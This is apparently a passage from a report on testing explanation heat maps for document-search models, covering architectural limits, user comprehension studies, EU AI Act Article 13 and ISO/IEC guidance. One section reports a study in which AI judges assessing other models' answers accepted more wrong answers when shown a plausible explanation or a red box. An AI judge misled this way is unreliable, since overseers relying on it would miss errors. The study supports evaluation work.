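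New architectures can make part of a test impossible to run. Nishankar and colleagues couldn't apply two attention-based methods to six of their seven transformer networks, because those six lack the attention matrix the methods need. A standard should therefore require each developer to publish how its model converts page pixels to visual tokens, including any resizing and merging. For models that accept images at varying resolutions, the tester should use the same settings as the service, since maps made from sharper images could locate words that users' maps miss. Occlusion maps could serve as a common reference because they don't require access to tokens.

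### Who is the transparency for?

A developer looking for a fault needs a map of what the model used, even if the map is hard to read. Someone checking a search result needs a map that is also readable. *There is More to Attention* (2025) argues that agreement with human perception should take precedence over other criteria, because people use explanation maps. That is a good reason to test whether people can read the maps, but not to rank agreement with human perception first. If the model relied on the wrong evidence, a map that matches the reader's expectations makes the mistake harder to notice.

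People can also be confident about explanations they have misunderstood. In the main study by Colin and colleagues, participants saw which images activated an internal feature of a vision model, and where. They then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for a standard supervised model and 71 for DINOv2, the lowest of six models. Yet when participants described features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2's features.

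Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, studied a similar danger in AI models that assess other models' answers. The judges saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, either alone or with an explanation supporting the answer. Across 14 judges, with a plain explanation, they rejected 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%, and 12.6% of correct answers, down from 23.3%. The judges became more willing to accept answers in general but did not clearly improve at telling right from wrong.

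In another experiment, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object named in the proposed answer. Twelve judges assessed 240 answers, half of them wrong:

| What the judge saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Correct answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 13.7 |
| A plain explanation | 57.5 | 4.0 |
| The explanation and a red box | 50.3 | 3.6 |

The box lowered the judges' error detection by another seven points and made almost no difference to correct answers. It surrounded the object the answer named, so it would have scored full marks on a localisation test even when that object was the wrong answer to the question.

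The judges were AI models, so the size of the effect may differ for people, and the experiment had no condition with a box but no explanation. Still, the result suggests a tenth item, which the insurer should add if staff will rely on the maps. Staff could check a mix of correct and incorrect search results with the real map, a random map or no map, while the insurer records how many errors they catch. If they catch fewer errors with the real map than with no map, the map is doing harm, even if it scores well on the other nine items.

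### What the law and ISO ask for

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the rule takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. According to the copy of the 2024 text published by DATUREX, a German consultancy, the instructions for use must also cover measures that help deployers interpret the output.

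Article 13 requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency" but does not specify how to measure it. It does not require a localisation test, or even a heat map. The insurer's document search would probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway, unless it contributed to one of the listed uses, such as setting prices for health insurance. Technical standards written to support the Act could add more specific tests.

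*Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) is a document from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Its stated scope is to describe methods that can meet different people's needs for explanation and to give guidance on when each applies. That scope includes no required localisation test or pass mark, so an organisation that wanted either would have to write it into its own contracts.
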